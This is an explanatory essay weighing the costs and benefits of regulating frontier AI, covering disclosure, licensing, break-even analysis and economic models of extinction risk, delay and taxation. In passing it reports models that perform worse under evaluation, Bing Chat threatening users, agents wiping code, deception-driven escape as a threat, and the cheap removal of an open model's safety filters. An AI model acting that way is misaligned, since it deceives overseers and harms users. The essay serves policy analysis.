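# Is Regulating Advanced AI Worth the Cost?

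## The argument for regulating AI and how it can be tested

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, audits, agreements and company commitments that constrain how people build or use artificial intelligence. Regulation is the part that governments enforce. Much of the debate since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build at great expense. Few supporters of regulating these models think it will be easy. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) describe the task as difficult and urgent in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an essay on the legal site Lawfare. They list many ways a rule could miss its target, but they don't think the difficulty is a reason to delay.

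That position rests on four premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause large harms that fall on outsiders, meaning people who neither built the system nor chose to use it.
2. Developers left to themselves spend too little on preventing those harms.
3. Feasible rules would reduce the harms somewhat.
4. The reduction is worth more than everything the rules cost, including the cost of carrying them out imperfectly.

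The argument works only if all four premises are true. The last two can be true of some rules but not others, so a person can favour compulsory incident reports and oppose licences without contradiction.

### Where the objections land

The large harms in question include a model that lets a non-expert make a biological weapon, or one that escapes human control through deception. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) give both examples in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that shares its title with the later essay. They judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have such capabilities. In 2025, however, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

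Critics of the first premise reply that these harms remain speculative, or that older tools already make them possible. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new regulatory regime until researchers understand the marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to behave much like earlier technologies. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they warn that drastic interventions could make things worse. As a review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, points out, they argue against aggressive safety legislation but not against rules on present harms such as deepfakes.

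The claim that developers underinvest in safety rests on a standard economic argument that companies do too little to prevent harms that fall on others. When someone uses an AI system to make a fake intimate image, the harm falls on the victim and doesn't reduce the developer's profits. Competition makes this worse because a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. But companies also want to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits, and twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Bengio and colleagues find little evidence so far on how well voluntary measures work over the long term. They are also unsure about legal liability, because victims struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility may lie with the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, or the user.

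A more basic objection is that no feasible rule would work, however bad the harms. A Hoover Institution paper argues that governments can regulate how AI is used, but that no single country can limit what capabilities exist, because dozens of nations and hundreds of institutions are developing AI with published knowledge and commercially available chips. This seems too strong for today's most advanced models. Bengio and colleagues cite figures that put the United States' share of notable models in 2024 at 64.5% and China's at 24.2%, and they expect the largest training runs to cost over $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continues. A rule in one or two countries could therefore reach most of the leading developers, at least until cheaper methods spread.

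People who raise the remaining objections accept that rules would help but argue that the drawbacks are too great. The competition objection, for example, is that a careful country will fall behind a careless one.

### From disclosure to limits on pace

"Regulation" covers controls of very different weight. The table puts them in order from light to heavy.

| Control | What the government requires | Main costs |
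|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers file or publish facts about their models, tests and precautions | Staff time |
| Incident reporting | Developers report serious failures and misuse | Staff time, and an office able to read the reports |
| Third-party audit | An organisation outside the company checks its safety claims | Auditors' fees, access to secret systems, some delay |
| Licensing | Developers obtain permission before they release a model, or before they train it | Delay, a new agency, an advantage for large firms |
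| Limits on pace | Developers pause, or avoid large jumps in capability between models | Benefits that everyone gets later or never |

The list includes five kinds of cost. Compliance cost is what a regulated firm spends in money and staff time. The cost of delay is the benefit that patients, customers and the firm lose when a product arrives later. Administration takes government money and scarce experts. Entrenchment happens when only large firms can afford to comply. Anderljung and Korinek concede that their proposals might concentrate the market, and would respond with subsidies for smaller developers and with antitrust law. Misuse of state power is the hardest to price. An official with the power to refuse licences on safety grounds could use it to punish a critic or favour a friend.

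The heavier costs come mostly from *ex ante* rules, which a developer must meet before release, rather than from liability, which applies after harm. In the strictest version that Anderljung and Korinek discuss, a company would have to present a "safety case", an argument to the regulator that its system poses no unacceptable risk. They put the burden of proof on the company because it knows far more about the technology than the regulator does.

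Light controls are cheaper but sometimes accomplish little on their own. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of the largest models to report their plans and test results. Anderljung and Korinek pointed out at the time that if a report revealed that a developer was about to release a dangerous model without safeguards, it was unclear what the government could do.

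### Why the rules are hard to carry out

Implementation difficulty is how hard a rule is to write, measure, enforce and update, regardless of whether its aim is good. With AI, the difficulty begins with measurement. GPT-3, an early large language model, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone discovered that it reasoned much better when told to think step by step. Passing a test is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored almost the same on benchmarks as the more reliable versions. Other models have performed worse under evaluation than elsewhere, which is a serious problem for a regulator whose rule depends on the evaluation.

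Definitions can also become outdated. Many proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training above which a model falls under the rule. The American order set it at 10^26 operations and the European Union's AI Act at 10^25. Anderljung and Korinek, who support such thresholds as a first step, admit that computation is a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Developers have since learned to improve models by using more computation when the model answers a question, which a training threshold does not count. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds imperfect but necessary, and advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as raising the number.

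Regulation also needs people and institutions able to carry it out. *Position* (2024), a paper on the research and talent that AI governance needs, warns that gaps in government expertise could make regulation counterproductive. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. The accompanying policy brief, Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, argues that licensing needs a dedicated agency and agreed standards, which would take months if not years to set up, and that it could impede safety research at poorer institutions. The brief raises many of the same concerns about the lighter regimes.

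Finally, a firm that dislikes one country's rules may train or release its models from another, and those models can still cause harm in the first country. An international agreement would close that gap, but governments negotiate slowly and give up some freedom to experiment with their own rules when they sign.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until AI is better understood could allow better rules, but by then AI would be harder to change. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can change the course of a young technology cheaply, but they cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

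Regulators of AI face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench useless measures, while waiting may leave society exposed. Applications in healthcare, finance and education already depend on a few models, so withdrawing or repairing one disrupts every application that uses it. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, it cannot recall the copies, and others can modify them. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models for less than $200.

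Collingridge's own remedy was trial and error, with small steps, flexible designs and mistakes with small consequences, so that people could learn before they committed themselves. This approach favours rules that a legislature can easily revise, but it works less well where the first error might be a catastrophe. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where harms are severe. It defers only the risks that depend on capabilities it does not expect soon, which seems sensible if developers can predict which capabilities are coming.

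### The break-even condition

Nobody can read the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe off past frequencies. Break-even analysis gets around part of the problem by asking how much harm a rule would have to prevent to repay its cost. A rule pays if

(reduction in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm) > cost of the rule.

In an invented example, a rule costs $2 billion a year, all costs included, and is meant to prevent a disaster that would cost $1 trillion. American regulators value a small reduction in the risk of death at about $10 million per death avoided, so $1 trillion corresponds to 100,000 deaths with no other damage. To break even, the rule has to cut the yearly probability of the disaster by 0.2 percentage points ($2 billion divided by $1 trillion).

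If the risk starts at 1% a year, the rule must remove a fifth of it to justify its cost, but if the risk starts at 0.1%, even eliminating it would not be enough.

A rule can pass this test even if it leaves most of the risk in place. Suppose the starting risk is 1% a year, the rule reaches developers who account for 60% of it, and it halves the risk they pose. The total risk falls by 0.3 percentage points to 0.7%, a reduction worth $3 billion a year against a cost of $2 billion. If half of the covered development then moves abroad and poses the same risk as before the rule, the reduction shrinks to 0.15 points. That is worth $1.5 billion, less than the cost, so the same rule fails.

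A stricter rule may prevent more harm and still not be worth its cost. Suppose a licensing scheme halves the whole risk, a benefit of $5 billion a year, but costs $2 billion a year to run and holds back products worth $8 billion a year. It reduces risk more than the leaky rule does but leaves society $5 billion a year worse off. If the developers who move abroad become less careful there, the scheme increases the risk and isn't worth adopting at any cost.

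Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of catastrophic risk from human-level AI are meaningless because there are no past data to calibrate them. This objection has some force against break-even analysis too, which does not require the probability itself but does require a judgement about how far a rule would change it. The break-even condition is also hard to test when the potential loss is very large. If the disaster would cost $100 trillion, the required reduction in risk drops to 0.002 percentage points, which almost any rule might achieve and no study could detect. This does little to support a rule, because an equally undetectable increase in risk would be enough to reject it.

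The simple formula also leaves out the value of what regulators learn from a rule. A reporting requirement might prevent no harm in its first year but still help them learn which stricter measure, if any, is worth having.

### Whether to wait for evidence

The dispute over "evidence-based AI policy" centres on the value of such information. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress had urged him to reject it, saying there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Seventeen researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that highly committal policy should require strong evidence of the risks it addresses. Such a standard is reasonable because a costly rule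 against a danger that turns out to be imaginary has no benefit to offset its costs.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) answer in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers also study what they can easily measure. A technology looks safe until its first disaster, and the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded. Lawyers advise firms not to write down the dangers their engineers notice, because the documents may become evidence in court.

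Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, for example, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, which need careful cost-benefit analysis. But they argue that ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules would reduce it. They list fifteen measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting.

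Supporters of the proposal reply to the complaint that it would burden developers by saying that the largest companies have already promised to do the most demanding items. Critics also complain that it would lead to heavier regulation later. Supporters reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

They also compare calls for more evidence with the tactics that tobacco and fossil fuel companies used to delay action. This is the weaker part of the case, because tobacco and climate change are famous precisely because the warnings were right, so such cases cannot show how often early warnings are wrong. Bommasani and colleagues use the same histories but say explicitly that AI companies need not share those industries' motives.

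The California study that Newsom requested after his veto is also the closest thing to a reply from the other camp, since its lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, was one of the seventeen researchers. It keeps the emphasis on marginal risk, but it counts historical cases, models and simulations as evidence alongside observed harm, on the ground that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know what it would do. It also favours public disclosure, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, which are all on the list of fifteen.

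So the two sides agree on a good deal about light regulation, but Stanford HAI doubts that even the lighter regimes are easy to run. Casper and colleagues call the downside of a registration rule practically negligible. This is plausible if the rule requires only a form, but much less so if it requires an outside audit. Britain is an example of waiting to regulate. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, trace British policy from 2016, when a parliamentary committee decided that further study should come before regulation. By the time they wrote, Britain had founded an institute to study the risks, but a government elected on a promise to regulate frontier development had not yet done so.

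Licences and limits on the pace of development are still disputed, and each premise of the argument for regulation needs its own evidence. Incidents at AI companies show what harms occur and what developers do when caution costs them money, and surveys record how researchers, the public and the companies judge the danger. Existing AI rules, and the longer histories of regulating medicines, aircraft, cars, nuclear technology, gene splicing and ozone-depleting chemicals, give some idea of how much an imperfect rule can achieve. Evidence on the costs comes from economic models, estimates of compliance spending, and natural experiments, which compare people or firms subject to a rule with similar ones that are not.

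## Economic models of how much precaution is worth buying

To apply the break-even condition, economists must put a price on a disaster that has never happened. They usually base it on the value of a statistical life, the $10 million that American regulators use for each death avoided. That figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has extended this method to human extinction.

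### Trading growth against survival

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), starts with a deliberately simple economy. AI raises consumption per person by 10% a year, about five times the historical American rate, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. If humanity survives, it keeps the higher consumption forever. Society chooses how many years to run the AI.

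To compare growth with survival, Jones measures both in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 ($10 million spread over 40 remaining years), and average consumption is around $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. Another year of AI therefore costs 1% × 6, or 6% of consumption, and brings a gain of 10%. At today's living standards the gamble pays. As people get richer, though, they value staying alive more highly relative to further consumption, and the cost of the gamble rises. Society should stop when

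value of a year of life (in years of consumption) = growth rate ÷ yearly risk.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

How long it takes for a year of life to become worth ten years of consumption depends on how quickly the welfare gained from extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. Economists measure this with the coefficient of risk aversion. When it equals 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, however rich people already are. The value of life then rises very slowly, and consumption must grow 55-fold to raise the value of a year of life from six years of consumption to ten. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years. The chance of surviving a 1% annual risk for 40 years is about 67%, so society should accept about a one-in-three chance of extinction.

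When the coefficient is 2, welfare cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, however much consumption grows. The value of a year of life becomes 7*c* − 1, where *c* is consumption relative to today's. That value reaches ten after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by only 57%, and the acceptable risk drops to 4%. With a coefficient of 3, the acceptable risk drops to 2%.

Jones says that his yearly risks, which nobody has measured, are "completely made up", and the results are very sensitive to them. If the yearly risk is 2%, another year of AI costs 12% of consumption and gains only 10%, so society should shut the AI down at once, even with logarithmic utility. If the risk is 1%, society with the same utility should run the AI for 40 years.

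His second version replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is some chance that everyone dies at the start. When risk aversion is 2, lifetime welfare is 325 units without AI and 342 with it. The gamble is worth taking only if the probability of survival times 342 exceeds 325, so the largest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise welfare only to its ceiling of 350, which would raise the largest acceptable risk to 7.1%.

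Longer lives make a much larger difference. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, life expectancy goes from 100 to 200 years, welfare after a successful gamble rises to 458 units, and the acceptable risk rises to 29%. This is because each additional year of life in this model is worth as much as the one before it, while additional consumption is worth less and less to someone who already has plenty.

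| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

The last column contains the best economic argument against slowing AI down. People are dying now of diseases that a capable AI might cure, and a cautious society gives up those cures as well as some income. But the calculation compares AI now with no AI ever. If a safer system could deliver the same cures ten years later, the loss from waiting would be the lives those cures would have saved in that time, which is far less than the whole benefit. Jones notes that waiting may be best while safety work reduces the risk.

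He also points out that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower. People alive today are also likely to disagree about how much risk to accept, since those with low incomes gain more from growth and would reasonably take bigger gambles than the rich.

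### How large a safety budget

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on making it less dangerous. The basic calculation values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Spread over the 10 or 20 years before the danger arrives, that comes to 5–10% of income a year.

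Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of GDP. He gives the comparison limited weight because the pandemic was short and few people would claim that 4% was the right amount.

The $100,000 is what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk, but real safety work removes only part of it. Jones therefore adds assumptions about how much risk spending can remove. In his main example, extinction has a 1% chance of happening after ten years. Unlimited spending could eliminate half of that risk, and spending one full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. Each further dollar achieves less than the one before.

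He then calculates the value of removing the part of the risk that spending can remove. Someone who is 40 today will have 30 years left when the danger arrives, so the life at stake is worth $7.5 million rather than $10 million. After discounting, that is about 120 times a year's consumption. Multiplying by the 1% risk, and then by one half, the share that spending can remove, gives a willingness to pay of 60% of a year's GDP (the model treats GDP and consumption as the same thing).

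Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar costs more than the safety it buys. In Jones's formula this happens if

share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP × number of years × willingness to pay < 1.

In the main example, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, which is above 1, so society should spend money to reduce the risk. The full solution is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. If the starting risk were 0.1%, or if spending were five times less effective, the product would fall below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

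Since nobody knows the right values, Jones ran 10 million simulations and drew the numbers at random from ranges that he chose:

- a starting risk between 0 and 2%
- a removable share between 0 and 100%
- between 0 and 99% of the removable risk eliminated by spending a year's GDP
- a value of life between $5 million and $15 million
- a period of 5 to 20 years before the danger arrives

The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The last two figures are shares of the assumptions tested, so the 33.1% is not a one-in-three chance that safety spending is a waste.

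The budgets also look too large on the paper's own figures. Spending 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years totals about 1.6 years of GDP. Yet Jones values removing *all* the removable risk at 0.6 years of GDP, and this spending removes only two thirds of that risk. The mismatch seems to come from the factor of ten in the formula, which counts the benefit of ten years of safety work but the cost of only one.

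If people pay in all ten years, the factor drops out, and the first dollar buys about 40 cents' worth of safety (a little more than 0.5 × 0.6, because the earliest spending is the most effective), so the best budget in the main example is zero. For the same reason, the simulated average of 8.1% is too high and the share of runs with no spending is too low.

This is a serious problem for the headline numbers in Jones's draft (labelled version 0.5), but less serious for the approach. With the costs counted in full, spending is worthwhile only if the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates of existential risk were 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Both estimates would exceed this higher threshold, although the survey questions were not limited to the next ten years.

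Jones's guess about how effectively spending reduces risk is a weaker part of the model. American GDP is close to $30 trillion a year, and nobody is proposing to spend anything like that on AI safety, so the effect of the first few billion dollars matters most in practice. On Jones's curve, $30 billion eliminates about 0.07% of the removable risk, but that number comes from the shape he assumed, not from observations of safety work. The real effect could be far larger if an inspection stopped one reckless release, or zero if the money only produced paperwork.

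### From spending to rules

Jones models money spent on reducing risk. He does not model regulation, and three things have to be added before his result supports it.

The first is the premise that developers left to themselves spend too little on safety. Jones shares this premise but leaves the choice of policy open. In an interview with Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he describes how a company can talk itself into racing. It reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it may be safer than its rivals, so it might as well take part. This plausibly explains why private spending falls short, but not by how much.

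Justifying a rule also requires showing that it would lead to useful safety work. Jones suggests a tax on the specialised chips that run AI, with the revenue going to safety research, and this is the policy closest to the model. A licence is much further from the model, because its benefit depends on whether officials can recognise a dangerous system.

Finally, the calculation assumes that everyone who benefits also pays. Extinction would kill people in every country, so a government that counts only its own citizens will spend too little. A government acting alone can also influence only part of the risk. Jones has discussed international controls like those on nuclear weapons, but he concedes that AI could be harder to contain because far more people may have access to it.

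### The case without a catastrophe

Some precautions might pay for themselves even if AI poses no risk of extinction. In March 2026 RAND, an American policy research organisation, published a break-even study of a $10 billion AI safety research programme. The study doesn't assume a catastrophe. According to a summary on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026), it examines whether a major national investment in trustworthy AI could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about the technology's risks, benefits and costs.

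If each death avoided is valued at $10 million, a $10 billion programme breaks even by preventing 1,000 deaths. If AI accidents and misuse cost the country $100 billion a year for ten years (an invented figure), the programme would pay for itself by reducing those losses by 1%, ignoring discounting. It could also repay its cost by making AI reliable enough for hospitals or banks to adopt it sooner. These requirements are much less demanding than Jones's, and later evidence could show whether the programme had met them.

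The size of future ordinary losses is uncertain, but *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson 2026), another RAND publication, gives reasons to expect a steady stream of them. It lists cases in which AI agents leaked sensitive information, wiped companies' code or disrupted commercial platforms. In a survey of companies already using AI, only one in five believed it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Earlier work by Jackson and a colleague described plausible incidents that would each cost millions to billions of dollars but fall well short of a national catastrophe.

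Jackson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's explanation of accidents in complex technology. When many parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and there is little slack to absorb mistakes, small failures combine into large ones, however good the safety devices are. Companies are now putting fast, unpredictable AI agents into systems of this kind. If enough accidents follow, their total cost could cancel out much or even all of what AI adds to the economy.

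This supports precaution, though not necessarily the kind in most proposals for frontier models. If some accidents are unavoidable, money spent on recovering from them may do more good than another test before release. Jackson puts more weight on how people deploy AI than on how developers build it, and he considers measures at levels from individuals and firms up to national government. His four scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. He assumes in all of them that AI's benefits will be large and varies only the harm, so we can't use them to estimate what a given precaution would be worth.

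A cost-benefit study also has to count the benefits lost to a restriction. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), written for RAND, models two extremes. In one, AI remains specialised tools that make human workers more productive. In the other, AI agents perform tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. The difference in growth between the two is roughly the cost of a rule that allowed the tools but banned the agents, if anyone could enforce it. Few actual proposals go that far, so they should cost much less.

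### Probabilities with no track record

Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that no past data exist to calibrate such estimates applies to Jones too. His range of 0 to 2% is a judgement. When he widens it to 0 to 10%, the average budget in his simulations rises from 8.1% of GDP to 20.7%, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 12.8%. A critic could eliminate most of the spending by narrowing the range to 0 to 0.1%, but that range would be no better supported by past data.

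These models can't justify a budget from assumptions that nobody has tested, but they are still useful for finding out where people disagree. For example, two people who accept the same value of life may differ over the starting risk, or over how much of it spending can remove, in which case arguing about the value of life won't settle their dispute.

### When the worst cases dominate

Very large losses pose a further difficulty, which economists debated in the context of climate change. Martin Weitzman of Harvard described it in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), and his argument applies to any hazard whose worst outcomes are unprecedented.

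Weitzman's argument starts from how quickly outcomes become less likely as they get worse. On a bell curve, extreme outcomes are so rare that they add almost nothing to the expected loss. On a "fat-tailed" curve, the probabilities shrink much more slowly. Weitzman showed that ignorance alone can produce a fat tail, because scientists who estimate a system's variability from a few observations cannot rule out that it is far more variable than it has looked so far.

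He combined this with the ordinary assumption that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. If risk aversion is 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to someone whose consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as much to someone at a hundredth. Now take some invented probabilities:

| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
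|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each worse case adds more than the one before, so the sum has no limit, and society should apparently give up almost anything to protect the future. If each case were a thousand times rarer than the last, the contributions would be 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and an analyst could safely ignore the tail. Weitzman called his result the "dismal theorem".

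He kept the amount governments should spend finite by putting a limit on the worst loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole. But the answer then depends mostly on where the limit is, which nobody knows. He concluded that a cost-benefit analysis that leaves out the tail can look far more precise than it is.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special assumptions about both probabilities and people's preferences. Under those preferences, society would pay an unlimited amount to remove a vanishingly small chance of total ruin, which no society does. He also stressed that governments can learn and change course before the worst happens. He accepted that extreme outcomes sometimes dominate a decision, but thought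 that anyone who claims this must show it for the hazard in question.

In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), Weitzman answered that his argument did not depend on the infinity. Even with a sensible limit in place, the tail can still matter more than everything else in the calculation. He added that carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that learning may come too late.

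Robert Pindyck of MIT showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once the worst loss is limited, a thin-tailed risk can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one, so the shape of the tail alone doesn't determine how much to spend. In later work with Ian Martin, he added that society can't judge catastrophes one at a time, because the right amount to spend on averting one depends on the others. For example, a country that paid the full price to avert each of a dozen disasters would run out of money.

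Nordhaus's point about preferences is persuasive, because an argument that justifies unlimited spending on AI risk would also justify it for asteroids and engineered viruses, and a government has to choose among them. His point about learning is weaker for AI than for climate, at least if the danger is a single event that leaves nobody to correct the mistake. It applies better to the accidents Jackson describes, which regulators can learn a lot from.

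Jones escapes the dismal theorem by giving extinction a finite cost, equal to the value of the lives lost. The problem returns when he counts people not yet born. Adding one future generation, the same size as the present population, raises the budget in his main example from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. With enough generations, almost any expense looks justified. Jones avoids this in his main results by counting only people alive today.

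Giving more weight to the future does not always favour caution. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones considers a case where AI brings infinite consumption and risk aversion is 3. When he lowers the rate at which society discounts the future, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI does not change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 27% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

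## Economic models of delay, speed limits and competition

Jones's models take the probability of catastrophe as given, but a society that waits may learn more about it, and researchers may use the time to make AI safer. Waiting also delays the benefits of AI and may let a less careful rival get ahead. Economists who have modelled these trade-offs disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to slow down.

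### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous. If it does, the sectors that kept the old technology are safe, but some of those that switched cannot go back. One of the paper's examples is chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

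In this model, people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology has a 10% chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous drops to 26%, and after twenty years to 11%.

A sector should switch when

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × loss if stuck.

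Suppose a sector would gain $1 billion a year by switching but has an even chance of getting stuck, which would cost $60 billion. At the start the expected loss is $1.5 billion a year (5% × 0.5 × $60 billion), so the sector should wait. After about seven years without a disaster, the expected loss falls below $1 billion. A sector with twice as much to lose should wait about fifteen years. These figures hold the gain and the loss constant, but both grow in the full model. The best path is therefore gradual, starting with the safest sectors and speeding up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

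Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a technology that improves faster can call for slower adoption. They assume that the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, so faster improvement means a worse disaster. Faster improvement also makes the distant future so valuable that a short delay hardly matters. The result holds when damages are large and only after an initial period, because early on the extra productivity can still outweigh these effects.

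Companies that bear only part of the damage from a new technology adopt it too quickly, and sometimes in the wrong sectors first. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A separate tax for each sector would correct this. If the government can't set one, it can still help by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. This argument supports restricting particular uses of AI, but it doesn't directly support slowing the training of new systems, because Acemoglu and Lensman do not model training.

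### Learning by doing

The case for waiting is much weaker if people learn nothing about AI's harms just by waiting. *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) considers harms that appear only when people use AI. In its model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so a society can't discover these harms without some adoption.

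Suppose that AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, that a harmful AI also does damage of 3 in each, and that the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. If the chance of harm is 40%, adopting AI everywhere loses 0.2 on average in the first period (1 − 0.4 × 3). By the second period, society knows whether AI is harmful. It keeps AI if it is harmless, which adds 0.54 on average (0.6 × 0.9). Society should therefore adopt AI at once despite the expected initial loss, as long as it can withdraw AI if it proves harmful.

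| Chance that AI is harmful | Best initial adoption if society can withdraw AI | Best initial adoption if it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everywhere | Everywhere |
| 30% | Everywhere | 59% of the economy |
| 40% | Everywhere | None |
| 50% | None | None |

(Some formulas printed in the 2024 manuscript give different figures, apparently because of slips in the algebra. The figures in the table follow from its payoffs.)

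The two economic models differ mainly in what they assume about learning, and which assumption is right probably depends on the harm. Before an AI model is released, testers can check whether it gives useful advice on making a pathogen, but they can't find out in a laboratory what ten years of AI companions do to teenagers. Testers also learn less from laboratory tests if models behave differently under evaluation, as some already have.

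In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), an opinion piece, Gans recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find the harms while they can still limit them. He accepts that AI's effects are likely to be hard to reverse. His main concerns are lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, not catastrophes that would leave nobody alive to learn from them.

### Why a tax may not be enough

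Economists usually prefer taxing a harm to forbidding it, because a tax leaves the decision to the firm, which knows its own business best. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) explains why this can fail for AI. In its model, the developer and the regulator sincerely disagree about the danger, and the developer is more optimistic.

Suppose a product would earn its developer $20 million. The regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that it does $500 million of damage to outsiders, an expected loss of $50 million. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so if the law makes it pay for whatever damage occurs, it expects to pay $5 million and releases the product. Bankruptcy law makes the problem worse, because a company can't pay more than it has.

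The government could instead charge the full $50 million in advance. That would stop this release, but it would not lead the developer to test the product on the right number of people. An optimistic developer expects the test to go well and lead to a profitable launch, so it is willing to pay to test on too many people. The government could correct the tax if it knew what the developer believed, but developers would then pretend to be pessimists to pay less.

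Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage rule. The regulator first either allows full release or limits the product to a set number of test users, then uses the test results to decide whether the product may go on general sale. The limit applies to every developer, whatever its private beliefs. In the model, this rule produces the best possible outcome, which an ordinary per-user tax cannot. A tax that confiscated all revenue from users above the limit would also work, but it would amount to a ban on exceeding the limit. Britain's financial regulator has run a similar scheme since 2015, and more than 50 others have followed.

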